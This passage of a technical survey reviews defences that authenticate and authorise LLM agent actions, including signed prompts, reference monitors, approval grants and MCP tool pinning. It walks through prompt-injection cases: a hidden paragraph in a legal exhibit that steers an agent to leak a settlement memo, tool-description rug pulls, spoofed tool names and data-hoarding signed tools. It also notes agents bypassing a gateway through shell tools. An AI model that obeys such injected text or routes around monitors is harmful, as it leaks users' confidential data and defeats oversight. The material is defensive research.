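The observed success rate of zero also has a margin of error. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of no successes in 300 attempts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. For either model alone, with 150 attempts, the limit is about 2%. If the three runs on each model reused the same 50 injected reviews, the attempts weren't independent and the limits are higher.

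These limits don't apply to other kinds of attack, because all 300 attempts used the same trick on the same task. An attacker who had read Peh's instructions would tailor an attack to them. Peh describes the result as a proof of concept that needs larger tests covering more kinds of attack.

### Contextual Integrity Verification

Peh's design leaves it to the model to respect the labels. Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, tries to enforce them inside the model, with a method called Contextual Integrity Verification. Each token gets one of five trust levels, which from highest to lowest are system, user, tool, document and web. The software computes a MAC for every token:

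tagᵢ = HMAC-SHA-256_K(xᵢ ‖ Tᵢ ‖ i)

where xᵢ is the token, Tᵢ its trust level, i its position and K a secret key. If anything changes the token or its level, the check fails and the software ends the request.

Gupta's software enforces its restrictions in the model's attention mechanism. At each layer, a language model updates its representation of every token with information from other tokens, and attention weights determine how much comes from each. The software sets certain weights to exactly zero, so no information flows along those paths. Generated text inherits the lowest trust level in its history.

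Gupta's proof that a low-trust token can't affect the model's state at a higher-trust position needs the opposite of the printed rule. As printed, the rule zeroes the attention weight when a token attends to one with higher trust. This stops text from a web page from drawing on the system prompt, which could help keep the prompt secret, but it still lets the web text change how the model represents the system prompt.

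Correcting the rule would leave a harder problem. A summary of the exhibit takes on its low trust level because it has to draw on it. The theorem protects only positions with higher trust than the exhibit, so it doesn't rule out the white paragraph changing the summary. A monitor could still use the low label to refuse a later tool call, much as FIDES does.

The claim that the method stops attacks thus rests on Gupta's tests, not on the proof. With Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate fell from 54% to zero on a set of 100 attack prompts and from 48% to zero on a set of 246. The output matched the unprotected model's token for token 93.1% of the time, and the response time rose from 4.4 to 9.2 seconds.

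Unlike Peh, Gupta also tested a version with unsigned labels, and 7.1% of attacks succeeded against it. It is hard to tell from this result how much signing adds, because a signature on a label matters only if an attack changes the label. Gupta's attacker can supply text but can't reach the server's memory, and the paper doesn't explain how such an attacker altered a label.

To use the method, the model's host has to replace layers of the model's code (20 in Gupta's test), record the source of each token before processing, keep the trust levels alongside the model's cached states, and hold the key where no attacker can reach it. A law firm that rents a commercial model over the internet can't do any of this itself. It would have to trust the provider to do it, and couldn't check the provider's MACs without the secret key. Gupta also notes that the method doesn't separate sources at the same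 trust level, so one hostile exhibit could still affect how the model reads another.

### Authenticated prompts and context

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, leave the model alone and sign what passes between the agent and its tools. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the design extends. It treats each instruction that the agent produces on the way to completing a task as a new prompt, derived from an earlier one. An authenticated prompt has five parts:

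P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

The agent uses its own private key to create the signature σ, which covers the other four parts and some metadata. Every derived prompt also stores the id, text and signature of its parent and of the root prompt, which is the user's original request. Because it stores only these two ancestors, a prompt doesn't grow as the chain gets longer.

The policy consists of allowed resources A, denied resources D and constraints C, such as a limit on the number of reads. When the agent derives a child prompt, the software combines the parent's policy with the policies of the tool and of the organisation:

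- A_child = A_parent ∩ A_tool ∩ A_org
- D_child = D_parent ∪ D_tool ∪ D_org
- C_child = the strictest of the three sets of constraints

An action must be on every list of allowed resources, and a single denial anywhere blocks it. Permissions can therefore only shrink along a chain, and a denial in the root prompt applies to every descendant. Rajagopalan and Rao prove both properties, which follow quickly from how intersections and unions work. They also set a maximum chain length.

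Suppose the lawyer asks the law firm's agent to summarise the folder for outside counsel without using the settlement memo. The root prompt P₀ allows files in the matter folder and email to counsel, and denies any file with "settlement" in its name. The file tool's policy allows any client file and denies password files. The firm's general policy allows client files and email. The agent then derives three prompts in a row.

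| Prompt | Request | Allowed | Denied | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁, from P₀ | search the folder for exhibits | matter folder | settlement, password files | allow |
| P₂, from P₁ | read exhibit 7 | matter folder | settlement, password files | allow |
| P₃, from P₂ | read the settlement memo | matter folder | settlement, password files | refuse |

Exhibit 7 contains the white paragraph, which causes the model to request the memo. The signature on P₃ and its whole derivation chain are valid, but P₃ inherits the denial in P₀, so the monitor refuses the call.

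Email is no longer on the allowed list at P₁, because the file tool's policy doesn't mention it. By the rule above, no descendant of P₁ can send email. To email the summary, the agent has to derive a fresh prompt from P₀. The signed lineage of that prompt links directly to the lawyer's request and does not show that the agent read the exhibit in between.

The other half of the design, authenticated context, does record the order of events. The context is the agent's stored history and results. It belongs to one user or agent and has a sequence number and a hash chain, and the software updates both after each operation:

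Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ σ_invocation ‖ result)

In the example, the search changes the context hash from H₀ to H₁ and the sequence number from 0 to 1. Reading the exhibit changes them to H₂ and 2. Each signed request includes the current sequence number, so if an attacker replays the search request later, the monitor rejects it because its number is still 0. If someone edits the stored history to add "the user is an administrator", the hashes no longer match. But the white paragraph entered the context through a properly signed read, so H₂ covers it like the rest of the exhibit, and removing it would also cause a mismatch.

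The context can also hold attestations, which are signed statements that a step has finished. For example, a policy could let the agent send an email only if the context holds an attestation that a partner approved the recipient.

The design has a gap if the agent is compromised rather than just misled. In the published checking procedure, the monitor verifies the signature on the call, then combines the policy attached to the call with those of the tool and the organisation. No step compares the attached policy with the parent's. A compromised agent could therefore leave out the lawyer's denial and sign the result with its own valid key. Rajagopalan and Rao say elsewhere that the monitor also verifies the parent's signature. That check would need the parent's policy, which the signature covers, but only the parent's id, text and signature are stored.

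### How far the reported 100% goes

Rajagopalan and Rao report 100% detection with no false positives across six attack categories that they call exhaustive. The paper lists 24 attack variants and explains why the design should stop each one. It doesn't give the number of trials, the models, or the harmless requests used to measure false positives, and it leaves the full evaluation to appendices that would be added after acceptance. If each variant ran once, detecting all 24 would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 12%, and that limit would apply only to attacks similar to those 24.

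Not all the defences on the list are cryptographic. The five "semantic drift" variants reword a forbidden request, for example by asking for "authentication files" instead of passwords. The design counters them with a language model that compares the current request with the root prompt. A perfect score on these variants therefore depends on a model's judgement, and Rajagopalan and Rao classify this layer as optional and advisory. The "ignore previous instructions" variant fails partly because a filter looks for those words.

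A companion paper, *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), applies signatures and policies to every call between agents, tools and data sources. It also reports 100% detection and no false positives, over 174 test cases. Those cases are 18 attack variants repeated across software frameworks and configurations. The results are decent evidence that the software behaves the same way in each framework, but they don't cover 174 different attacks.

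Of the eleven attack patterns in the same paper, cryptography alone stops one, session fixation (a way of hijacking a login session). Policy checks stop the other ten, including prompt injection and data theft.

### A valid signature on a misled request

Prompt injection is a problem for policy checks rather than signature checks, because the attacker doesn't need to forge anything. The hostile text causes the agent to make a request, which the agent signs with its own key. Rajagopalan and Rao describe a case in which a poisoned financial report leads a model to request a file of credentials. The policy denies any path containing "credential", so the monitor blocks the read "despite valid signature from the authenticated LLM".

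A signature proves where a request came from, but not that the user wanted it. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their methods "do not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions".

At the law firm, the outcome then depends on what the policy allows. Suppose the lawyer hadn't excluded the settlement memo, and the firm let the agent email anyone named in the case file, which names the opposing party. The white paragraph could make the agent read the memo and send it to that party, and every signature, hash and sequence number would still be valid.

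Rajagopalan and Rao say the biggest limitation of their design is policy writing, because the software can't tell whether a policy is complete or correct. According to the companion paper, a missing policy adds no constraints. So if a firm forgets to write one for its email tool, emails are still properly signed, but the tool adds no restrictions on them.

After such a leak, the signed record would still show an auditor which key made the request, which policy applied and what the agent had read beforehand. It wouldn't prove that the lawyer typed the original request, because in this design the agent's key signs the root prompt too. To prove that, the firm would need evidence from outside the agent, such as a login record or a signature from the lawyer's own device. Shield is stronger on this point, since the user signs the query before the application receives it.

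### Keeping the user's words intact

A monitor sometimes depends on the origin of a message. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that base their policy on the user's request. Before the agent runs any tool, a second model reads the latest user message and lists the permitted tools and arguments. This works only if the user wrote that message.

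That assumption fails after compaction, when the harness replaces a long history with a model-written summary. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in Codex and in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the harness inserted this summary as a user message. The summary mixes the user's words with text from documents, and the monitor then treats all of it as the user's request.

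In one experiment, the user gives the agent a landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. An attacker wrote the notice, which states a different account number as plain data and contains no instruction. After the conversation is compacted into a summary, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. When the policy model read the summary, it permitted payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, or 91%. A second policy model did so in 59% of cases. Neither model permitted the payment when it read only the user's own messages.

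The fix is to give the agent the summary and give the policy model only the user's own words. Fei and colleagues do this with three checks:

1. When a user message arrives, the harness computes a MAC over its exact text, the session, its origin and a counter.
2. At compaction, a trusted component copies the user's messages word for word and computes a second MAC over the whole ordered list.
3. Before the policy model runs, a gate verifies all the MACs and confirms that the list contains as many messages as the harness has tagged so far.

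If any check fails, the gate installs an empty policy, which permits nothing. An attacker who tampers with the records can therefore stop the agent from working but can't influence what the policy allows.

Tagging each message doesn't prevent replay. In tests on 76 banking transcripts, a version with only the individual tags always accepted a replayed message. A version without the count always accepted a list from which a later message, such as "cancel that payment", was missing. In each of 608 trials covering eight kinds of attack, the complete gate passed on either exactly what the user had said or nothing.

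Fei and colleagues also ran 40 attacked tasks from start to finish. Without the gate, 18 of the 40 policies included the attacker's account or address, and the agent completed 7 of the attacker's actions. With the gate and the same summary, no policy included either, and no attack succeeded. Five of the policies would still have allowed the attacker's call because the user's request did not specify a recipient.

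These tests show more about when the cryptography itself matters than the evidence for the other designs does. Fei and colleagues built a simpler filter, modelled on one that OpenAI uses in Codex, which keeps user messages apart from summaries without any MACs. Within a single running program, it gave the policy model the same text as the gate did in all 40 tasks. When the records passed through a file that the agent could write to, the filter failed because it accepted replayed messages. The gate needs no MACs if the harness keeps the user's messages somewhere the agent can't write to.

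The gate trusts whatever the user sends, including text pasted from somewhere else. It also can't help with a value that the user leaves to a document. Suppose the lawyer tells the agent to send the summary to the address in counsel's latest letter. The lawyer's message is authentic, but it doesn't contain the address. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any monitor that has only the text of such a letter to go on:

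(rate of accepting genuine values) − (rate of accepting forged values) ≤ TV

TV is the total variation distance, as in Pant and colleagues, between what the monitor reads when the letter is genuine and what it reads when the letter is forged. If the attacker copies the usual format well enough, TV is zero, and the monitor must accept forged addresses as often as genuine ones. Signing the lawyer's messages doesn't change this, because the signatures cover the same words in both cases. To do better, the firm has to authenticate the source of the letter, for instance through a signature from counsel's system. That would expose a forged letter, but not a wrong address in a letter that counsel really sent.

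## How should each action be authorised?

Even when every message comes from a verified source, the system must still decide whether the agent may send a particular email to a particular address. In the designs described so far, the monitor makes this decision just before the tool runs.

Narisetty and colleagues regard every credible defence of this kind as a reference monitor, an idea that computer security researchers have used since the 1970s. A reference monitor checks each access against a policy and has to meet three requirements:

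- Every action passes through it.
- Attackers can't tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to verify.

An ordinary product can fail on any of these. If the law firm's agent has a command line, it may be able to use it to send email without going through the email monitor. If the agent can edit the policy file, injected text can make it change the policy. And if a language model writes the policy, people can verify the code that enforces it, but they can't verify that the model will always write good rules.

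A monitor must also check the arguments of each call. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks, all of which control which tools an agent can use. None of them checks argument values by default, so an agent allowed to send email can send it to anyone.

### Progent's rules and who writes them

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a monitor whose policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. In simplified notation, the law firm's rules might be:

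```
forbid read_file   when name contains "settlement"
allow  read_file   when folder = "client matter"
allow  send_email  when to = "outside counsel"
```

Progent applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. By default, the agent gets an error message explaining the refusal and can try something else.

People can write general rules that stay fixed and take priority. A language model writes the remaining rules for each task using only the user's request and the list of tools, so no untrusted text can influence the first version. The model may then propose changes as the agent learns more.

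Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The tasks on the list are to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack, so the model proposes allowing three more tools. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits messages to that recipient. One of the recent emails then contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model might propose allowing that too.

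Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one using an SMT solver, a program that settles questions about logical formulas. If the proposed policy allows nothing that the current one refuses, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. The solver flags both the Slack tools and the forwarding as expansions, but it can't determine which the user wants. Until the model limits the Slack recipient, an attacker could also use an injection to message anyone through the newly approved tool.

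On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the 1.0% depends on the rules that the model wrote. The first policy, without updates, lowered the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this review need not take much time.

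*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned of two problems in an earlier version of Progent: hostile tool results could cause an update to loosen the policy, and the guarantees depend on hand-written policies being correct and complete. The solver deals with the first problem if somebody rejects the bad expansions, but the second remains. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that needs only the task's own permissions, such as persuading a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product. Their figures come mostly from fixed sets of attacks, though Narisetty and colleagues have since tested Progent independently.

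### Keeping the policy off the agent's machine

Developers can build Progent into the agent's own software or run it as a proxy between the agent and its tools. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, argues that a permission system inside a compromised process is compromised too. aiAuthZ therefore keeps the policy and the keys on a separate machine, the gateway, to which the agent has no credentials. At the law firm, it would work like this:

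1. The lawyer's software sends each message with a MAC. This covers the user, the session, a hash of the text, the time and a random number that the gateway accepts only once. By default, the time must be within five minutes of the gateway's clock.
2. The gateway records the message as the latest one in the session. Every tool call has to quote that message's identifier, which stops working after a set period.
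3. For each call, the gateway checks the lawyer's role, then arguments such as file paths, web addresses and recipients, and finally a limit on how often the tool may run.
4. If the call passes, the gateway can add any password it needs and forward it. The agent knows the password only by a placeholder name.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks in which someone without the owner's rights requests something dangerous. One model refused all eight, and the lowest refusal rate among models that completed the set was 38%. The gateway blocked every dangerous call the models made, which Kodathala notes is unsurprising because the policy denied those tools to anyone but the owner.

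A more informative comparison used nine cases from an earlier study of agent failures. The full design blocked all nine, while a version with argument rules but no check on who sent each message blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the owner is allowed to use, so checking the tool and its arguments could not distinguish the impostor from the owner.

Like a signature, an identity check doesn't help against the white paragraph in the exhibit, because any call the paragraph causes has the lawyer's authority. Only the argument rules and rate limits can restrict such a call. The same was true in Kodathala's small test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the main defence was a list of known payees. The gateway blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of tasks completed when there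 was no attack fell from 100% to 80%. No attack had succeeded against either of the two models without the gateway, so in this test the gateway reduced useful work without lowering the attack success rate.

The separate machine protects the policy, but it doesn't ensure that every call passes through the gateway. Kodathala connected the gateway to two existing agent products and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. An operator can prevent this by disabling the built-in tools or by putting the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. Keeping the passwords on the gateway also limits what a tool that bypasses it can reach.

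### Approving a tool or approving a call

A rule that allows email to outside counsel doesn't restrict what the email says. The firm may want a person to approve each important message, and the protection then depends on exactly what the approval covers. Dongol shows this with two small agents that differ only in what their approvals cover.

In Tool Approval, the agent repeatedly reads an email, waits for Alice to approve a reply, and sends that reply. Her approval permits the next use of the send tool, whatever its arguments. Suppose an attacker's email contains the instruction "send the private data", and the model follows it after Alice has approved her reply but before the agent has sent it. The monitor allows the call because there is an unused approval, and the private data gets out. This also uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks Alice's own reply.

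In Call Approval, Alice approves the exact arguments of a call. The monitor blocks the injected call because its content differs from her reply, so the attacker receives only what she approved. Her approval can still be used for the reply itself.

A small leak remains if the attacker can time the messages. If the private data is identical to Alice's reply, the injected call matches her approval and the reply goes out one step early, so the attacker can learn whether the two are the same. Dongol proves that Call Approval is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of messages, but not against one who also sees when each step happens. Such a match would be very unlikely for a long document, but the leak matters more if the private data is a yes or no.

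### A click in the interface and a grant from a server

The click on "confirm" before the 6 March email at Zhao's law firm is weak evidence of permission, because the agent's own software displayed the question and recorded the answer. If that software was faulty or compromised, it could have shown one recipient and emailed another, or recorded a click that never happened.

A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, distinguishes such a click from a grant of authorisation. The original version, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), proposed using existing standards for agents, including OAuth, a common way to give one application limited access to another. According to its IETF page, a working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with a new version. Zhao quotes the new version as stating that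 local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". They have to be tied to a grant from the authorisation server.

Under OAuth, the server issues the permission and the agent presents it as an access token. The receiving service checks the server's signature on the token or queries the server to confirm that the token is valid. A mail gateway that required such a token would have rejected the email of 6 March, because the server had issued no permission for it.

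A grant doesn't always mean that a person approved something, since an agent can also obtain grants on its own behalf. The draft leaves the policy on such grants to whoever deploys the agent, and the firm has chosen to exclude them.

A grant can also be much broader than one action. The website API Evangelist's summary of the draft describes "transaction tokens" that reduce a long-lived grant to a single call. The March version (IETF, 2026) also requires the user to delegate authority to an agent that acts for them. Systems then use the user's identity to decide on requests and include it in their audit records.

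### One approval, several executions

*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) limits how long and how many times an agent can use a permission. When the server approves a request, the protocol issues an execution token for one action on one resource. The token expires soon, even if the agent never uses it. The receiving system rejects any attempt to use it a second time.

An action authorised with single-use tokens can still happen twice, even if no token is reused and no attacker is involved. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan et al., 2026) describes a user who approves one $500 transfer. The server issues a token and the transfer succeeds, but the bank's confirmation gets lost, so the agent requests the transfer again. If the server has recorded only that the first token is spent, it can issue a second one for the same approval, and the user pays $1,000.

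Agents often repeat requests in this way. Xu and colleagues tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions whose outcomes were left uncertain. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after delegation or a restart. A server that tracked only tokens issued a new token each time the agent repeated a proposal.

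Their system, CapLease, counts executions per approval instead:

1. The server stores one record for each combination of an action and a user's confirmation, together with the number of executions allowed. If the agent requests the same thing again, it gets the existing record.
2. Before the call, the server marks one execution as taken and creates a key for it. It does this in a single indivisible step, so two copies of the agent can't both take the last one.
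3. The call carries the key. If the reply gets lost, the agent's software tries again with the same key, and the receiving service returns the earlier result without repeating the action.
4. When a receipt with that key arrives, the server marks the execution as complete.

If the user allowed b executions, then

actions carried out ≤ calls admitted ≤ permissions issued ≤ b

The first inequality holds only if the receiving service recognises repeated keys. In 12,000 tests in which Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the software at various points, CapLease never caused a duplicate with such a service, but duplicates did occur with a service that ignored the keys. A plain server-side database with the same records worked equally well, so the protection comes from the stored count, not the form of the token. In the same study, Progent blocked most unauthorised first actions but none of the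 repeats, because its rules don't count executions.

The server also has to recognise the same action when the agent phrases it differently. A general comparison missed 13.9% of equivalent pairs in a test set, and rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9%. Other set-up mistakes do more damage. Wrongly labelling tools that change things as read-only led to an unsafe action in 97% of the security test cases, because the check that precedes CapLease let those actions through.

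A rollback can also let an agent reuse an approval. If the harness keeps approvals in the conversation and then restores an earlier state, an approval the agent has already used can appear unused. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend storing approvals and execution counts outside the prompt, where neither a rollback nor the agent can change them.

Revoking an approval after a timeout stops the agent from trying again but doesn't show whether the first attempt went through, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out. The user has to find that out from the receiving service.

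### How delegated rights shrink

An agent that delegates work to another agent should pass on only rights it has itself, as with the shrinking permission lists in authenticated prompts. Under *Agent Control Protocol*, each delegated set of rights must be a subset of the delegator's, and a hash link to the parent permission lets the software verify this at every step. The first token also sets a maximum length for the delegation chain. Revoking an agent's token cancels every permission derived from it.

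Giving each delegate only a subset of an agent's rights doesn't limit what the delegates can do in total. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each of which may also buy one. Neither has more rights than the first agent, yet together they can buy two items. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) identifies the same weakness in payment systems for agents, where retries, parallel calls and delegation undermine the assumption that each authorisation is used exactly once.

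Xu and colleagues solve this by subtracting the uses an agent delegates from the number it has left. Suppose a partner at the law firm lets the document agent send the same notice to counsel up to three times before noon. If the agent delegates one of these sends to a mail agent, with a deadline of 11 o'clock, it has two left. The mail agent can't extend the deadline, change the notice or send it twice.

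### A grant for one email

The email of 4 March in Zhao's case had a proper grant, number g-5531, which a user named Alvarez had approved. The firm's gateway only logged deliveries, and Zhao recommends that it also check the grant before it delivers an email. Suppose it does, and that the firm adds an expiry time and a limit of one use:

```
grant:        g-5531, signed by the authorisation server
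approved by:  Alvarez, 4 March, 10:02:11
agent:        document agent
action:       send an email
recipient:    outside counsel
attachment:   file with hash 9f2c...
expires:      4 March, 10:12:11
uses:         1
```

The gateway compares each request with these fields, itself computes the attachment's hash, and checks with the server that the grant's one use is still available. The table shows the decisions it would make. Except for the repeated emails, the grant in each row is unused and has not expired.

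| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The approved email at 10:02:14 | deliver | every field matches |
| The same attachment to a press address | refuse | wrong recipient |
| The settlement memo to counsel | refuse | wrong hash |
| The approved file with one comma changed | refuse | wrong hash |
| The approved email with a blind copy to the press | refuse, if the gateway checks copies | extra recipient |
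| A grant edited to name the press address | refuse | invalid signature |
| The approved email again at 10:03, with a new token | refuse | no uses left |
| The approved email again on 6 March | refuse | expired |
| The approved attachment to counsel, with the settlement memo pasted into the message | deliver | the grant doesn't cover the message text |

The last row is a serious gap because an injection can put anything in the body of the email. If the approved recipient were the opposing party, an injection that put the memo in the body would disclose it to them.

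The firm can close the gap by adding a hash of the email's subject and text to the grant, much as CapLease ties each approval to the complete arguments. Alvarez would then have to approve the email again even after correcting a typo.

The firm's policy lets one grant list several documents for the same recipient, so that a person can approve a batch at once. The server then has to count uses separately for each document. If it only limited total uses to three for a batch of three, the agent could send the first document three times and never send the others.

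## How are tools and outside agents authenticated?

A grant for one email doesn't show that the tool sending it is the one the law firm chose. An LLM integration usually depends on components that other people control, such as tools, the servers that run them, agents at other companies, and the model itself. The owners can change these components after the firm approves them, and an attacker can imitate some of them.

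Many harnesses connect to tools through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its software kits had passed 400 million downloads a month by July, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The harness requests a list of tools from an MCP server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that defines its arguments. The harness puts this information in the prompt, and the model uses it to choose a tool.

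### A description that changes after approval

Suppose the firm approves a tool that extracts text from scanned exhibits. A month later, the server's operator adds a sentence to the tool's description, telling the model to attach the settlement memo to every request so that the tool can match names. Security researchers call this a rug pull. The tool still works and the lawyers never see its description, but every prompt now includes the new instruction.

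MCP allows a server's list of tools to change. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server that supports change notices should, but doesn't have to, send one when its list changes, and only subscribed clients receive it. Tool definitions have no signature field.

The firm can protect itself by pinning the tool's description. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes a "tool fingerprint", a hash of a tool's description and schema, and an alert when the schema no longer matches the stored version. If the firm's gateway also blocks the tool until someone reviews the change, the changed description never reaches the model. The fingerprint as defined doesn't cover annotations, which are a server's claims about its own tools, such as that a tool only reads data. MCP requires clients to distrust annotations unless they trust the server.

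Pinning shows that the description is the one the firm approved. If the tool runs on somebody else's server, the operator can change the code without touching the description, so the fingerprint stays the same.

SEP-1766, a proposal to build this kind of pinning into MCP, was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004*. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes in the July revision, mentions neither pinning nor tool signing.

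### Two tools with the same name

A pinned description doesn't help if the model picks a tool from a different server. In MCP, tool names are expected to be unique only within one server. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) connected five models to a legitimate server and an attacker's server, then asked the models to fetch a dataset. The attacker controlled only its own tool's name, description and arguments. The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's tool in 50 trials.

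| Attacker's tool | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name and description, unrelated arguments | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name and description, matching arguments | 6% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated name, description claiming official approval, matching arguments | 0% | 50% | 42% | 4% | 20% |

In the middle row, Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user which tool to use in the other 94% of trials. The two tools looked identical to the model, so a random choice would have picked the attacker's tool half the time. The 100% rates may therefore reflect a detail of the test, such as the order in which the tools appeared. The last row is better evidence that wording can influence a model's choice, because the legitimate tool had the more suitable name in that test.

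The harness can prevent this confusion by adding a server identifier to each tool name, as MCP recommends. The identifier should come from the firm's own settings, since MCP warns that the name a server gives itself may not be unique.

### Signed manifests and public logs

A tool's publisher can sign its releases, as software publishers have long done with their packages. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) describes a signed release that contains a manifest (a file describing the tool), the tool's code, and the other software it depends on. A hash identifies the exact version.

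The firm then has to decide what to pin. If it pins the publisher's key, it accepts every update signed with that key, including a malicious one. Pinning one version avoids that risk but delays security fixes until someone reviews them.

A signature also doesn't expire by itself, so an attacker could offer the firm an old version with a known flaw. Publishers can prevent this with a second signed file that names the current release, provided the firm rejects outdated copies of that file. If someone steals the signing key, the publisher has to revoke it, and the revocation has to reach every system that checks signatures.

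*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) suggests publishing tool schemas in a transparency log, a signed public record that operators can only add to. Website certificates already have such logs. When a server returned a schema, the firm's gateway could check its hash against the logged one. An operator then couldn't give one customer a special version without publishing it or failing the check. The log would have to cover descriptions too, because a rug pull can leave the arguments unchanged. Someone would also have to review the entries, since being logged doesn't make a description safe. The study presents this as a design direction that has not yet been validated.

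*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a security layer around MCP that signs messages, checks tool definitions, and protects against replay attacks. It is an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, not an adopted standard.

### What MCP authenticates today

The Model Context Protocol's (MCP's) current rules mainly cover who may call a server, and even that authorisation is optional. A draft of the rules recommends that servers reached over the web follow its OAuth procedure and that local servers take their credentials from the machine they run on. WorkOS, which sells login software, describes the same arrangement in the July revision, but says many implementations still omit a required check that an access token was meant for the server receiving it. Without that check, a token issued for one server might work on another.

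The July revision tightened the procedure. If an authorisation server's response identifies its issuer, the client must now verify that issuer before continuing, and it must never reuse one authorisation server's credentials with another. These rules make it harder to trick the firm's software into sending login details to the wrong place. Following them doesn't show whether the text-extraction tool's description is safe or what its operator does with the exhibits.

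### Signing each tool request

Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, a paper first published in January, use "manifest" for something different, a record of a single tool request:

M = (Mᵤ, Mₘ, τ)

Mᵤ holds what the user can see, such as the task. Mₘ holds the tool, its arguments and the permitted scope, and τ is the time. The system handles each request in four steps:

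1. It converts the manifest to a fixed format, so that the same request always produces the same hash.
2. It checks the manifest against the policy and rejects it if it is too old. In one example the limit is 300 seconds.
3. If every check passes, a protected hardware module signs the hash.
4. A verifier checks the signature and adds the request to a log before the tool runs.

The log combines hashes in pairs, level by level, until one is left. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, proving that one of 50,000 requests is in the log takes about 16 hashes.

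Jamshidi and colleagues tested the system with up to 50,000 synthetic manifests. In four simulated settings, including healthcare and finance, it rejected 98.7% to 99.4% of invalid requests, and verification took less than 5 milliseconds on average. Removing signatures raised the share of invalid requests accepted from 0.8% to 18.7%, and removing the age check lowered the detection of replayed requests from 99.1% to 22.8%.

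The remaining 0.8% is puzzling because a sound signature check should reject every altered manifest, and the paper doesn't explain which invalid requests got through. The published algorithms also don't check whether a request has already run, so an exact copy sent within the 300 seconds might pass. About a fifth of verifications failed at every workload size, which the researchers attribute largely to delays in sending out notice of revoked keys. Their table of settings has placeholders for the signature scheme and the number of runs, so other researchers can't repeat the tests exactly.

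The threat model excludes insiders, a compromised model runtime and a malicious verifier. The design also doesn't stop a rug pull, in which a server changes a tool's description after the tool has been approved, because it signs the model's requests and not the server's descriptions.

### A correctly signed tool that leaks

A signature on a tool wouldn't show that the tool is safe, because it covers any hidden routine along with the rest of the code. Aun and colleagues built a signed text-extraction tool that does its job but secretly keeps documents from earlier calls. When the agent later sends an invoice to the permitted text-extraction service, the tool adds a salary sheet from an earlier call. The signature is valid and the destination is allowed, but the service isn't cleared to see the salary sheet.

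They ran this tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits the files and internet addresses a tool can reach. With its network controls on, the defence blocked every direct transfer to an unlisted address, but the tool still leaked the earlier documents in all three trials of each of the seven configurations. Aun and colleagues also generated 91 variants of malicious tools. A list of allowed addresses stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's server, but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted server.

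Such a tool can also cause label-tracking systems to mislabel data. CaMeL labels a reply mainly by the tool's identity and the inputs to the current call. If the tool answers a public query with a salary sheet it saved from an earlier call, the reply gets a public label.

Aun and colleagues' own defence, germline execution, assumes that the tool may be malicious and limits the data it can access. The system starts the tool once, in a clean process that never receives user data. For each call, it makes fresh copies of that process, gives each copy only the documents that its destination may receive, and discards the copies afterwards. The copy that can contact the text-extraction service receives only the invoice, so the hidden routine still runs but cannot add the salary sheet.

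The researchers detected no leaks in 153 attack runs with this defence, while the alternatives leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. They also prove that the defence holds for any signed tool if the copies are properly isolated and the original process contains no user data. The proof doesn't cover leaks through timing, and it assumes the firm's labels are right.

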